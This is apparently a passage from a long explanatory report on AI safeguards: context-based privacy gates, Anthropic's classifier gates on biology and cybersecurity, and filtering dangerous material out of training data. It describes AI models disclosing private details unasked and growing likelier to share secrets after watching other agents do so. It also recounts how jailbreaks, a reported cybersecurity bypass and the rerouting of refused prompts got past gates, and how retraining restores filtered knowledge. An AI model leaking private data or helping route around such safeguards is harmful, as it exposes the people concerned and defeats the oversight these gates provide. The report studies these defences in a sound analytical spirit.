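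Here the developer supplies the norms through the examples and the rewards. Users don't have to write rules, but they have little say in what the model learns, and later training can undo it. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned to be more helpful may start disclosing private details without being asked, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A trained model also cannot distinguish treatment advice from a dinner anecdote unless its input includes facts that show the difference.

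### Labels that follow the data

A third approach relies much less on the model's judgement. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach a label to each piece of data that lists who may read it. When an agent combines data, the result keeps only the readers that all the sources share, following the same lattice rules that governments use for secret documents. Suppose Perry's doctor and cardiologist may read his health file, and his doctor and financial adviser may read his calendar:

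{doctor, cardiologist} ∩ {doctor, adviser} = {doctor}

An agent may send a message based on both sources only to the doctor. Before each message is sent, a program compares its recipients with the list on the label and stops the message if any recipient isn't on that list. The program doesn't have to interpret the word "hypertension", and rewording the message won't get it past the check.

Each tool the agent uses labels the data it returns. This is practical for a company's shared files, because the storage system already lists who may open each one. It is harder for a remark in a conversation, because nobody has written such a list.

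The labels can quickly become too strict. A language model mixes everything in its input, so the system has to assume that any sentence the model writes might depend on all of that input. If the agent has read Perry's health file, it can no longer write to his adviser, even about his income. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion, in which every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels become useless.

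Costa and colleagues reduce the problem by keeping restricted data out of the main model's input. The model receives only a placeholder, which it can pass to another tool without reading the contents. If it needs information from the contents, a separate model with no access to tools can provide it in a restricted form, such as yes or no. With suitable rules, their system stopped every attack in a benchmark where outsiders plant instructions in the data an agent reads. Under those rules, it also completed 8% more tasks than a simpler agent when both used GPT-4o.

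Attacks that use planted instructions are a different danger from an assistant's everyday misjudgements. Rules against these attacks may allow a yes-or-no answer because it leaves little room for planted instructions. But answering "Does Perry have hypertension?" with a yes or no still reveals the whole secret.

Reader lists also don't record purpose, so the doctor's anecdote would pass because the cardiologist is allowed to read the file. Like the labels on secret documents, they do not prevent harmful combinations. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can watch an agent's actions may also infer secrets from its choices. The scheduling assistant leaked information this way when it offered Tuesday or Thursday depending on a confidential interview.

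### Whose norms the gate applies

All three repairs assume that somebody knows the right norm. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu object that norms change over time and differ between cultures, and that the law is a poor substitute for them. Photographing a stranger on a train, for instance, may be legal and still violate the stranger's privacy. They also argue that AI researchers have borrowed only part of Nissenbaum's theory. The full approach includes judging whether a flow that breaks an existing norm might still be justified, based on who gains and who loses from it and which social values it affects. A benchmark with fixed labels doesn't allow for that judgment.

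Even the benchmarks leave some cases unsettled. In Mireshghallah and colleagues' data, the average task has 147 facts, with about 7 labeled to share and 84 to withhold. The other 56 or so have no label because the three roles disagreed or GPT-5 was unsure. When Gupta and colleagues asked people to check their labels, the people agreed with 86.5% of the labels on which facts were appropriate and 80.6% of the labels on who could see them. Leak rates of 20% or more on such tests may therefore include some cases where a reasonable person would agree with the model.

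Disagreement about norms makes a perfect score unlikely, but it is a poor reason to give up on such gates. Hardly anyone thinks an assistant should give a landlord a tenant's disciplinary record just because it has the record in memory. A gate can enforce the norms people agree on and ask the user about the rest, though frequent questions would soon become tiresome.

An agent's sense of what is normal can also shift as it talks with other agents, whereas a written policy would stay the same. *Got a Secret?* (2026) found that agents became more likely to share sensitive details after seeing other agents do so.

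### What the gate has to know about people

A gate that uses context also needs more private data than one that only looks for card numbers. To decide whether Perry's assistant may mention his blood pressure, the gate needs information about his health, his relationship with the recipient and what he is trying to do. Patil and colleagues' agents protected secrets by pooling their histories. This creates a single record of everyone's questions, which carries the same risks as an AI provider's stored prompts.

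Models may also add to such a record by guessing. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) reports that some leading models, given three facts about a person, had inferred more than 120 attributes after eight rounds. The instructions required the models to keep earlier attributes, which encouraged this growth. Still, a gate that used such a profile would base its decisions partly on things the person had never said.

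Checking labels requires less information, because the program doesn't need to read the contents. Labels can still reveal something private, since a file that only Perry and an oncologist may open suggests a diagnosis. An organization can limit the exposure further by giving the gate a recipient's role instead of a full profile, running the gate on its own computers, and deleting the gate's records after a short time. However, deleting the records also limits how far back the gate can check for combinations.

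### Purposes that nobody can check

A recipient can lie about who they are or what they want. When someone tells a hospital's assistant "I'm her new doctor", both the stated identity and the implied purpose may be false. A login or a professional register can confirm identity. *IDP-Bench* (2026) cites earlier work that treats privacy and authenticity as "two sides of the same coin". The two are connected here because a gate that applies privacy norms to an unverified identity may disclose information to an impostor.

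Purpose is harder to verify because it concerns what the recipient will do later. A hospital can partly make up for this by limiting doctors to their current patients' records and reviewing unusual access afterwards. It also knows who its doctors are and can discipline them. A public chatbot asked about a virus has no comparable records to check, and often has only the user's word for why they are asking.

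## Classifier gates on dangerous knowledge in deployed AI models

A company that can't check why people ask its chatbot about viruses can still train a classifier gate to limit which subjects the chatbot discusses. Anthropic has published a good deal about how its gates work and some of the ways they have failed. Nearly all the figures come from the company itself, which has a commercial interest in showing that its models are safe.

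### From written rules to a trained classifier

Anthropic calls these gates Constitutional Classifiers. Each is based on a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language for what the model may help with. For example, the rules allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled group under the treaty that bans chemical weapons. A language model uses the rules to write example conversations, some permitted and some forbidden, and Anthropic trains the classifier on them. The classifier then screens both users' messages and the model's answers.

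Developers can train a gate on generated examples instead of waiting for real attempts to build a weapon, which are presumably few. When they change a rule, they can generate new examples and train again. But the classifier can learn only distinctions that appear in the text, so it can't distinguish between two virologists who send the same question for different reasons.

The first version, from 2025, reduced the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic. It also refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests and increased computing costs by 23.7%. When Anthropic offered rewards for breaking the system, participants found one universal jailbreak, which works for many forbidden requests.

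This version screened questions and answers separately, and later tests found attacks in which neither looked harmful on its own. Anthropic therefore built a classifier that judges each answer together with its question. This cut successful attacks by human testers by more than half but required 50% more computing.

A two-stage design brought the cost back down. The first stage is a probe, a very small classifier that uses the numbers the model already computes while producing an answer. It screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a larger classifier. The first stage can raise many false alarms without disrupting users, because a flag only triggers a closer check. Google's probes for Gemini work similarly, handing doubtful cases to a language model.

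| | First version | Next version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Universal jailbreaks found by testers | 1 | 0 |

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a service with 10 million harmless requests a day, it would mean 5,000 refusals instead of 38,000. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on 198,000 attempts to break the new version and found one serious vulnerability. That is a count of vulnerabilities, while the 4.4% is the share of attacks that succeeded, so the two can't be used to calculate how many times more robust the gate has become.

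These results are good, but the task was fairly easy. Anthropic had long used its classifiers to block only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Few innocent people ask such questions, so a gate can block them all without refusing many innocent users.

### Fable 5 and the blocking of biology

By the time Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it was no longer certain that a narrow gate was enough. Its models had become better at real scientific work, and it was worried about well-resourced groups using them for high-risk biological research. It therefore gave Fable a much broader gate, which sent most requests about biology and chemistry to a fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8. Other classifiers did the same for cybersecurity and for distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). A small group of approved organizations got the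 same underlying model under the name Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards removed.

Anthropic reported that fallbacks of all kinds occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. This is an average, and the rate varies widely between users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 3% of all sessions are about biology and the gate interrupts every one, while it interrupts another 1% of all sessions on other subjects. The average would be 4%, but a biologist would hardly ever get a full session with Fable.

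In outside tests of Fable 5, the effect of the safeguards depended heavily on the subject. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% with the safeguards active. Opus 4.8, the fallback model, should have been able to answer many of the blocked questions, so the test probably counted at least some of them as wrong without sending them to it. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed itself and 17.6% of those that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. Its overall pass rate was 22.0%, which implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks.

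Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, defends accepting this many false positives. He argues that Anthropic would not have released Fable without the gate, so users who now get the weaker model 5% of the time would otherwise get it all the time. That is convincing for a programmer or a lawyer. A biologist gets the weaker model for most work either way, so the release neither harms nor helps them much.

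A fallback inconveniences an innocent user less than a refusal does, but it also gives a harmful user an answer. Using one makes sense only while the fallback model is much less useful for causing harm. By August, Anthropic had replaced Opus 4.8 with the more capable Opus 5 as Fable's fallback, so an attacker caught by the gate in August would have reached a stronger model than one caught in June. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points out that in Anthropic's attack tests of the later Fable 5.1, every successful break occurred on the fallback model. The gate had evidently moved these attacks to a weaker model without stopping them.

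### What an 85% cut in fallbacks measures

The August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Fable could then explain lab results and symptoms, teach biology and help doctors with more clinical work. The gate still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

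The 85% figure is the drop in total fallbacks, not an error rate. Suppose the old gate blocked 1,000 biology requests a day, 100 of them correctly, and the new gate blocks 150, including the same 100. Mistaken blocks then fall from 900 to 50, and the new gate still stops everything the old one was right to stop. But if the old gate was right to block 120 requests, and the new gate's 150 include only 100 of those, the drop is still 85%, and 20 requests a day that should be blocked now get through.

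Anthropic's announcement does not give the share of harmless biology requests that the gate still blocks or the share of harmful ones that it lets through. The company says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, but "generally" could mean 90% or 99.9%. Publishing a precise rate of missed requests could help an attacker judge whether to keep trying, but outside evaluators could check the rate in confidence and publish only whether it met a standard.

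In September, Anthropic listed biology among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates, even though its biology gate refuses to help with ordinary vaccine research. Anthropic probably counts an error only when the classifier fires on content outside the subjects it is meant to cover. Blocking a harmless virologist's question about a vaccine would then count as correct because the question falls within those subjects, although it is a false positive when judged by the consequences for users.

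Blocking by subject is nevertheless a sensible response to questions that innocent and malicious people ask in the same words. A classifier can recognise virology from the text without inferring the user's intentions, and most people never need a frontier model's help with virology. The people hindered are almost all professional researchers, including those whose work could do the most to prevent a pandemic.

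Later versions have kept this arrangement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable 5.2, released in November, as having strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, and directs organizations doing beneficial biomedical research to apply for access to Mythos instead. Anthropic said the cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5.1, released in September, produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

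### The June suspension

Fable 5 was unavailable for most of June because of a cybersecurity concern, not a biological one. On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable and Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past the cybersecurity safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

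The company argued that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. It said the behaviour fell within the gate's safety margin of probably harmless requests. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, who had read the Amazon report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

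The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic admitted that the classifier also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often, as *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) also reported. Some of this overblocking remained in September. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and paddo attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards firing on unrelated tasks.

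The repair took less than three weeks, far less time than anyone would need to fix a published dataset. But Anthropic repaired the gate by making it block more requests, including some from legitimate programmers. A company that responds to every reported bypass this way may eventually block much of what makes its model useful.

### Scientists whose purpose nobody could establish

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases of biological research that worried the company's investigators. All involved models older or smaller than Fable. The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic did not accuse them of intending harm. It withheld the names of their institutions and countries, so outsiders can't check its judgement.

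The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made a virus more dangerous. Such work can help scientists design vaccines, but it can also help someone make a weapon. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. Investigators looked further because of both the military connection and the scientific content. They found that the request came from a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models.

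In this case the gate worked as Anthropic intended, at least at first. The wider investigation was less successful, as the operator returned within days of Anthropic banning the accounts. The platform's developer also changed the service so that prompts Claude would refuse went to more permissive models from other companies. Claude continued to help edit documents about the same research.

Another scientist exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks to plan and analyse experiments on a dangerous animal virus. The classifiers on stronger models blocked this kind of work, so all of it took place on two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic estimates that these models provided mainly clerical help. If so, the gate greatly reduced the harm without stopping the project, much as a fallback is meant to.

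The gate had much less effect on the other three. In one, Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on a family of viruses in about an hour. The classifier let the work pass because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. The remaining two involved toxins that might lead to medicines or weapons. One researcher asked Claude to keep the agents' identities vague in progress reports, which looks suspicious but could reflect ordinary secrecy about unpublished work.

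Anthropic designed the classifier to keep novices from making known weapons, so it considers the result in the toxin cases intentional. It concludes more broadly that in highly technical fields, "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm". This follows from the problem of identical questions, and the cases illustrate it well. But they can't show how often the gate is wrong, because nobody knows which of the projects were harmful, perhaps not even the scientists. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, a secret Soviet weapons programme whose thousands of researchers mostly believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

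The same report also describes a procurement manager in Moscow who used Claude to obtain goods with civilian and military uses while hiding where they would end up. The manager asked for price quotations, tender documents and lists of suppliers. These requests were harmful in combination, though Anthropic notes that they seemed "individually mundane".

### Trusted access as a source of context

Anthropic concludes from the biology cases that it can safely offer its strongest biological capabilities only to trusted users. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. Anthropic had expanded the program by November, and it reports that other AI companies have taken similar steps with their own advanced biology capabilities.

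Verifying users provides information that the text of their questions lacks. In terms of Bayes' rule, a virology question has the same likelihood ratio whether or not its sender is verified, but the base rate of harmful senders can be much lower among verified users. A gate can then reasonably allow questions from verified users that it would have to block from the public.

Whether the base rate is lower depends on what the company verifies. A virology degree is evidence of competence, and a competent person is better able to make a weapon than a member of the public, so qualified virologists are surely overrepresented among the people who might successfully misuse a virology answer. The check therefore has to cover the institution and the project, and probably who is paying for the work. In the first biology case, the most telling fact was the military institute, which a check of the scientists'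 qualifications would have missed.

A company also has to exclude some honest people. A student without a laboratory, a retired scientist or a researcher at a little-known university may struggle to prove a legitimate purpose. Anthropic does not serve some countries, so scientists there can't apply even if their work is harmless. Determined people who are excluded may turn to resellers, as several people in the cases did, and the provider then knows less about them than if it had let them register.

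### Eleven months without a gate on contractors

Exempting a trusted group from classifiers is only as safe as the vetting of its members. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on conversations through the platforms it uses to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, often with checks too weak to stop even the less demanding kind of biological threat that Anthropic plans for. The company acknowledged that before April 2026, someone who posed that kind of threat could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

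A software setting meant only for internal use caused the gap. It turned off both the blocking and the logging that would have sent suspicious conversations for review, which helps explain why the gap lasted so long.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from safety testing, which left 62. This is reassuring, since a large effort to build a weapon would probably have left more traces. But the search relied on a model judging text, so it could have missed a contractor whose questions resembled ordinary research.

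Anthropic revised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons after discovering the gap. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's disclosures, describes the change as a quiet retroactive downgrade but notes that the risk rating did not rise above "low". Testing the classifier could not have revealed this failure, because the classifier never received the conversations. An estimate of how much a gate protects the public has to include the share of traffic that passes through it.

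### How far the comparison with anonymization holds

A gate on a live model has some advantages that publishers of anonymized data lack.

After Netflix released its ratings, anyone with a copy could keep testing them with newer methods without Netflix knowing. But someone attacking a live gate has to send requests to the company that runs it, so the company can study them, retrain the classifier and close the account. The company can also make attempts expensive, and Anthropic charges for some requests that its biology classifier refuses in order to disrupt coordinated attacks.

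But updating a classifier changes only future decisions. Retraining it in August does not delete a dangerous answer that a user saved in May. Banning an account doesn't keep the person out either, as Anthropic found when the platform operator returned within days. Updating a gate is therefore most useful when a harmful project needs help over a long period, and of little use when a single answer is enough.

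Independent releases, which exposed Alice's diagnosis, are also a problem for classifier gates. The platform operator could combine answers from Claude with answers from a more permissive model, and neither company would see the other's half of the conversation. If the permissive model can supply the missing piece, a stricter gate at Anthropic may not prevent the combination.

A more important difference is what the attacker gains. In a re-identification attack, a correct match completes the task because it immediately tells the attacker whose diagnosis it is. A dangerous biological project would still need materials, equipment and skilled laboratory work. Suppose a novice has a 1 in 10 chance of getting the materials and a 1 in 10 chance of then doing the work successfully. Even with complete instructions, the novice has only a 1 in 100 chance of success. A single failure of an AI gate is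 therefore less serious than it would be if the attacker needed only an answer.

The argument is much weaker for an established laboratory, where both chances may be close to 1. Some of the scientists in Anthropic's cases described access to specialist facilities, and one appeared likely to have the relevant virus samples. A model may mainly save these scientists time. The gate can also affect the later steps, since a capable model could help a novice choose equipment or work out why an experiment failed.

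Recent tests suggest that models can save a lot of time but still lack judgement. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an exercise in which participants used Claude Mythos 5.2 on a difficult biology task. Graders estimated that the participants' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model had not reached the company's higher threshold for biological risk, but doubts that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden improvement.

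The comparison is least reassuring about counting failures, because there is no list of the people who wanted a biological weapon and got useful help from a chatbot. A hospital might also reasonably accept a small risk for each patient because each failure harms one person or a few, but with a weapon that could kill thousands, even a tiny chance of success may be too high.

### Whether cost and delay are enough

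When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible. It aimed to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale.

Some evidence suggests that classifier gates have made models harder to jailbreak. A bounty programme for Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing, although the UK government's AI testing body made progress towards one during a brief initial test. Attackers who get past a gate may also end up with a less capable model. In tests of the earlier Constitutional Classifiers, some jailbreak methods reduced a model's score on difficult science questions from 74% to as little as 32%. Other methods reduced it less, and Anthropic warned that attackers could probably find ways to preserve more of the model's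 ability.

Developers add that the alternative is unworkable. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, Anthropic said that treating a narrow jailbreak as grounds for recall would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have begun drafting a common way to rate jailbreaks. Anthropic's proposal would rate each jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many tasks it works for, how much effort an attack takes and how easily others could find the method. This would be better than treating every bypass alike. The June incident would probably have scored low, because weaker models could do the same work.

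Making an attacker's work harder and slower helps only if somebody uses the extra time to find the attacker. Anthropic's record on this is mixed. Its investigators traced the first biology case from a single blocked request to a whole platform, but the contractor gap went unnoticed for 11 months. The scientist who worked on the weaker models had exchanged thousands of messages before Anthropic acted.

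The phrase "at scale" also fits some dangers better than others. A criminal who breaks into computer networks for money usually needs to do it many times, so a company that detects the method after the first few victims can still protect many others. Someone planning a biological attack may need to succeed only once, so the company can't count on learning from early attacks. Delay can still help, because the preparations may take months and involve other people who might notice them.

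In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz raises a related objection to the way Anthropic decides how much protection it needs. He argues that the company's new definition of its threshold for novel biological weapons considers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise, and leaves out other ways a model could help. The scientists in the September cases already had that expertise. If they wanted to cause harm, a model that made them several times faster could matter a great deal without replacing any of them.

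The case for relying on cost and delay is therefore strongest against novices, who need a lot of help and are likely to make mistakes that attract attention. It is weakest against a state laboratory with trained staff, money and access to several models, which can pay for refused requests, replace banned accounts, and may need the model for only a small part of the work.

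## Filtering dangerous material out of training data

In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson found a new medical hypothesis by reading published papers. Some reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous and its platelets less likely to clump. Others reported that people with Raynaud's disease, in which cold turns the fingers white and numb, often have viscous blood and sticky platelets. The two sets of papers hardly cited each other, and nobody had suggested in print that fish oil might help with Raynaud's. Swanson called such connections "undiscovered public knowledge". A small clinical trial later found that fish oil helped some patients.

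No single paper contained the hypothesis, so a librarian who wanted to suppress it would have had no paper to remove. Developers face the same difficulty when they filter a language model's training data. Gates on live requests screen questions that the model may already be able to answer, while a training filter is meant to keep the model from learning the answers. But the filter is usually stateless, judging each document separately, while the model learns from all the documents that pass.

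### Naming a city from its distances

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model could combine such pieces of information. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements giving the distance between "City 50337" and other cities, such as 16,900 km to Sydney. "City 50337" stood for Paris, but no statement mentioned Paris, and all the other cities were at least 2,000 km away from it.

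In principle, a few distances are enough to identify City 50337 as Paris. Its distance from Sydney places it on a circle around Sydney. A distance from Toronto would give a second circle, which crosses the first at no more than two points, and a third distance usually rules out one of them. A filter that looked for documents identifying City 50337 as Paris would find nothing to remove.

The researchers trained ten models on about 5,000 statements for each of five hidden cities. On average, the models named the right city 56% of the time, without seeing the statements again or writing out their reasoning. They did less well on other tasks. From examples of inputs and outputs, they could usually define a simple function such as x + 14, but they struggled with more complex ones. When the examples mixed two unnamed functions, the models seldom identified the pair, though they still did better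 than the baseline.

Treutlein and colleagues gave four tasks to both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and GPT-4 did better on all of them. They still thought that current models were unlikely to make such inferences about anything relevant to safety, because that would require much more complex reasoning. That view was reasonable in 2024, but both models are now several generations old.

Later work has found other inferences of this kind. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts from earlier training to interpret examples they see later. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model trained to give 19th-century bird names began to act as if it lived in the 19th century. But inferring a period or a persona is easier than deriving an exact technical fact, so these results don't show that a model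 could rebuild a dangerous procedure.

A chess experiment comes closer to a developer's problem because it removed one skill and left everything around it. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained models only on games without a check, which is an attack on the king that the opponent must answer at once. They then showed the models a check for the first time. In 65% to 68% of games, the legal reply these models ranked first was the one the player had actually made, compared with 68% to 71% for models trained on all games.

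The models had not fully learned the rule, though. In a related experiment, the training games included checks but the model was not trained to answer them, and it gave about half its probability to moves that ignored the check. It had learned from ordinary positions what a good move looks like, and its main gap was not having learned that check makes most of those moves illegal.

### How a filter chooses documents

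*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter for biology text that might be relevant to weapons. The filter first screens documents for technical terms. A language model extracted these terms from 15,231 papers on the subject, and checking reduced them to a list of 6,178. About 92% of documents contain fewer than two of the terms and go straight into the training data. A small classifier estimates the probability that each remaining document is about the unwanted subject, and the filter removes those above a threshold.

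The researchers set the threshold at 0.0105, so the filter removes a document even if the classifier thinks it is almost certainly harmless. The choice matters a good deal. These are the shares of documents removed from the final part of the training data, which contained more science than the rest:

| Filter | Documents removed |
|---|---|
| Keywords only | 9.36% |
| Keywords, then classifier with threshold 0.0105 | 4.96% |
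| Keywords, then classifier with threshold 0.5 | 2.02% |

Running both stages on all the data added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. The larger drawback is the loss of useful text. In a test, the keyword screen caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. Its list includes "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccines", which appear in plenty of ordinary medical writing.

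Mohri and Duchi (2026) found in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that large models with enough training benefit even from text that developers usually discard as low-quality. They studied quality filters, but a safety filter that removes 8% of all documents presumably also loses some of this benefit.

A filter can keep more useful training data by removing only parts of documents. For example, a news item about hydroponic farming might mention *E. coli* in a single sentence. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) built a filter that skips individual tokens (words or parts of words). They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their filter reduced the models' medical ability as much as removing whole documents did, with less damage to the models' knowledge of biology.

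Developers also have to test a filter by training a model on the data it lets through. Chen and colleagues, who filtered out weapons material at Anthropic, compared six classifiers on test documents written by a language model. The classifier that was most accurate on those documents did badly on real data. When they added it as a second check, a model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on harmful questions than a model trained with no filter.

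Companies publish much less about how they filter the training data for their own products. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI has disclosed that it filtered hazardous biology from the training data of a model it released for download. But Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that the leading companies are "incredibly secretive" about training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing personal data and sexually explicit material from a new model's training data, and leaves filters tailored to individual harms for later.

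### What filtered models fail to learn

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. They tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself, where guessing would score 25%.

| | No filter | Keywords only | Keywords, then classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted biology, choosing from four answers | 43.0% | 35.4% | 35.3% |
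| Unwanted biology, judging each answer separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 25.7% |
| General knowledge | 44.9% | 43.2% | 43.9% |

The second row is the better measure because a model that sees all four answers together can compare them for clues. In the original version of the test, always picking the longest answer scored 46%. The filtered models did no better than guessing on the second-row measure, and they lost only one or two points on general knowledge.

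But the unfiltered model had not learned much of the dangerous material either. The researchers trained it only until it scored 50% on the original test, just four points more than the longest-answer trick. Their results show that a filter can keep a fairly weak model from learning such material, but not how well it would work on a much stronger one.

Filtering had a smaller effect in Anthropic's experiment, where it lowered a model's score on questions about weapons of mass destruction from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction because the model's margin over random guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores on tests of prose, code and general knowledge did not drop significantly.

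Rathi and Radford got a much larger effect by filtering tokens. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored about as well as guessing on medical exams. It predicted medical text no better than a model trained on unfiltered data with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole medical documents instead, the equivalent figure was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models.

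These results depend on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors to their classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues found the same in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), where they tried to keep a model from learning Spanish from a collection of children's stories in English and Spanish. The model's Spanish improved quickly when even a few Spanish stories got past the filter.

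An alternative to filtering is to train on the flagged text, confine what the model learns from it to a small part of the network, and delete that part after training. Much of what the model learns from unflagged documents on the same subject ends up there too. In a test on Wikipedia, this method removed knowledge of biology with less damage to other knowledge than filtering did, but made training on general knowledge 6% slower.

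Filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrower behaviours, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because exact scientific facts come from few documents, while a tendency such as rudeness requires no precise knowledge. A model can learn to be rude from ordinary text such as novels.

### Teaching the material again

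Anyone who downloads a model can train it further, so filtering has to withstand attempts to put the dangerous knowledge back. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on 305 million tokens of papers like those they had removed. After 10,000 steps, the models still had less of this knowledge than the unfiltered model, whereas earlier safeguards had generally failed within a few hundred steps.

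That is a considerable improvement, but 305 million tokens is only about 0.055% of the original training data, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train for longer at little cost. They expect good training material to be the greater obstacle, since the harmless research collection they used, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to produce.

Marosi and Antal show why filtering becomes less of an obstacle as models improve. They removed 97% of the text about the programming language Rust from the training data of a 7-billion-parameter model. The filtered model predicted 52% of Rust terms correctly, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model. When they restored the data, the filtered model closed half of this gap with 2.1% of the training that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. It already knew a good deal about programming, and much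 of Rust resembles other languages.

In another test, they withheld examples of naming countries' capitals and restored them at different points in training. One model needed less data to catch up the more it had already learned about other things. At the last three points, it needed 15%, 11% and then 1.8% of the data that a new model would have needed.

In Rathi and Radford's results, filtering set larger models further back in medicine than smaller ones, yet the larger models could recover with a smaller share of their original training data, less than 0.2%. Both effects occur because a larger model learns more from the text that remains, which makes its weakness in the missing subject stand out more but also makes that subject easier to learn later.

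Filtering is still harder to undo with further training than removing knowledge after a model has learned it. Chess models that had never learned to respond to a check needed 5 to 20 times as much data to learn the skill as models that had learned it and then had it removed.

A low test score can also give false reassurance. Marosi and Antal trained a model on a text notation for molecules, but gave it no practice in writing the digit that closes a ring of atoms. The model assigned the correct digit a probability of 0.0004. Two training steps after they restored the practice, the probability was 0.36. A developer who had tested only the first model would have concluded that it needed far more training to learn the skill.

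### Supplying the missing facts

Filtered models can use information they never learned if someone gives it to them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary, because they could still read and reason about biology. Adding a safeguard that disrupts a model's processing of the subject made it harder for the models to use the supplied text, but no defence the researchers tried worked when someone both supplied the text and retrained the model.

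A model with web search can find text that was filtered out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could find it too, so the model may add little. This argument holds for a single fact but is less convincing for a combination of facts. Swanson's two literatures were both available to doctors in libraries, yet the connection between them went unnoticed. A model that can read hundreds of papers in an afternoon may help most with finding such connections.

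A company that runs a model itself can screen search results before the model reads them. It cannot do this for a model that people run on their own computers, so filtering the training data matters most for downloadable models. Filtering would also help a company when its other gates fail, as Anthropic's did with its contractors, because a model that never learned the material has less to reveal.

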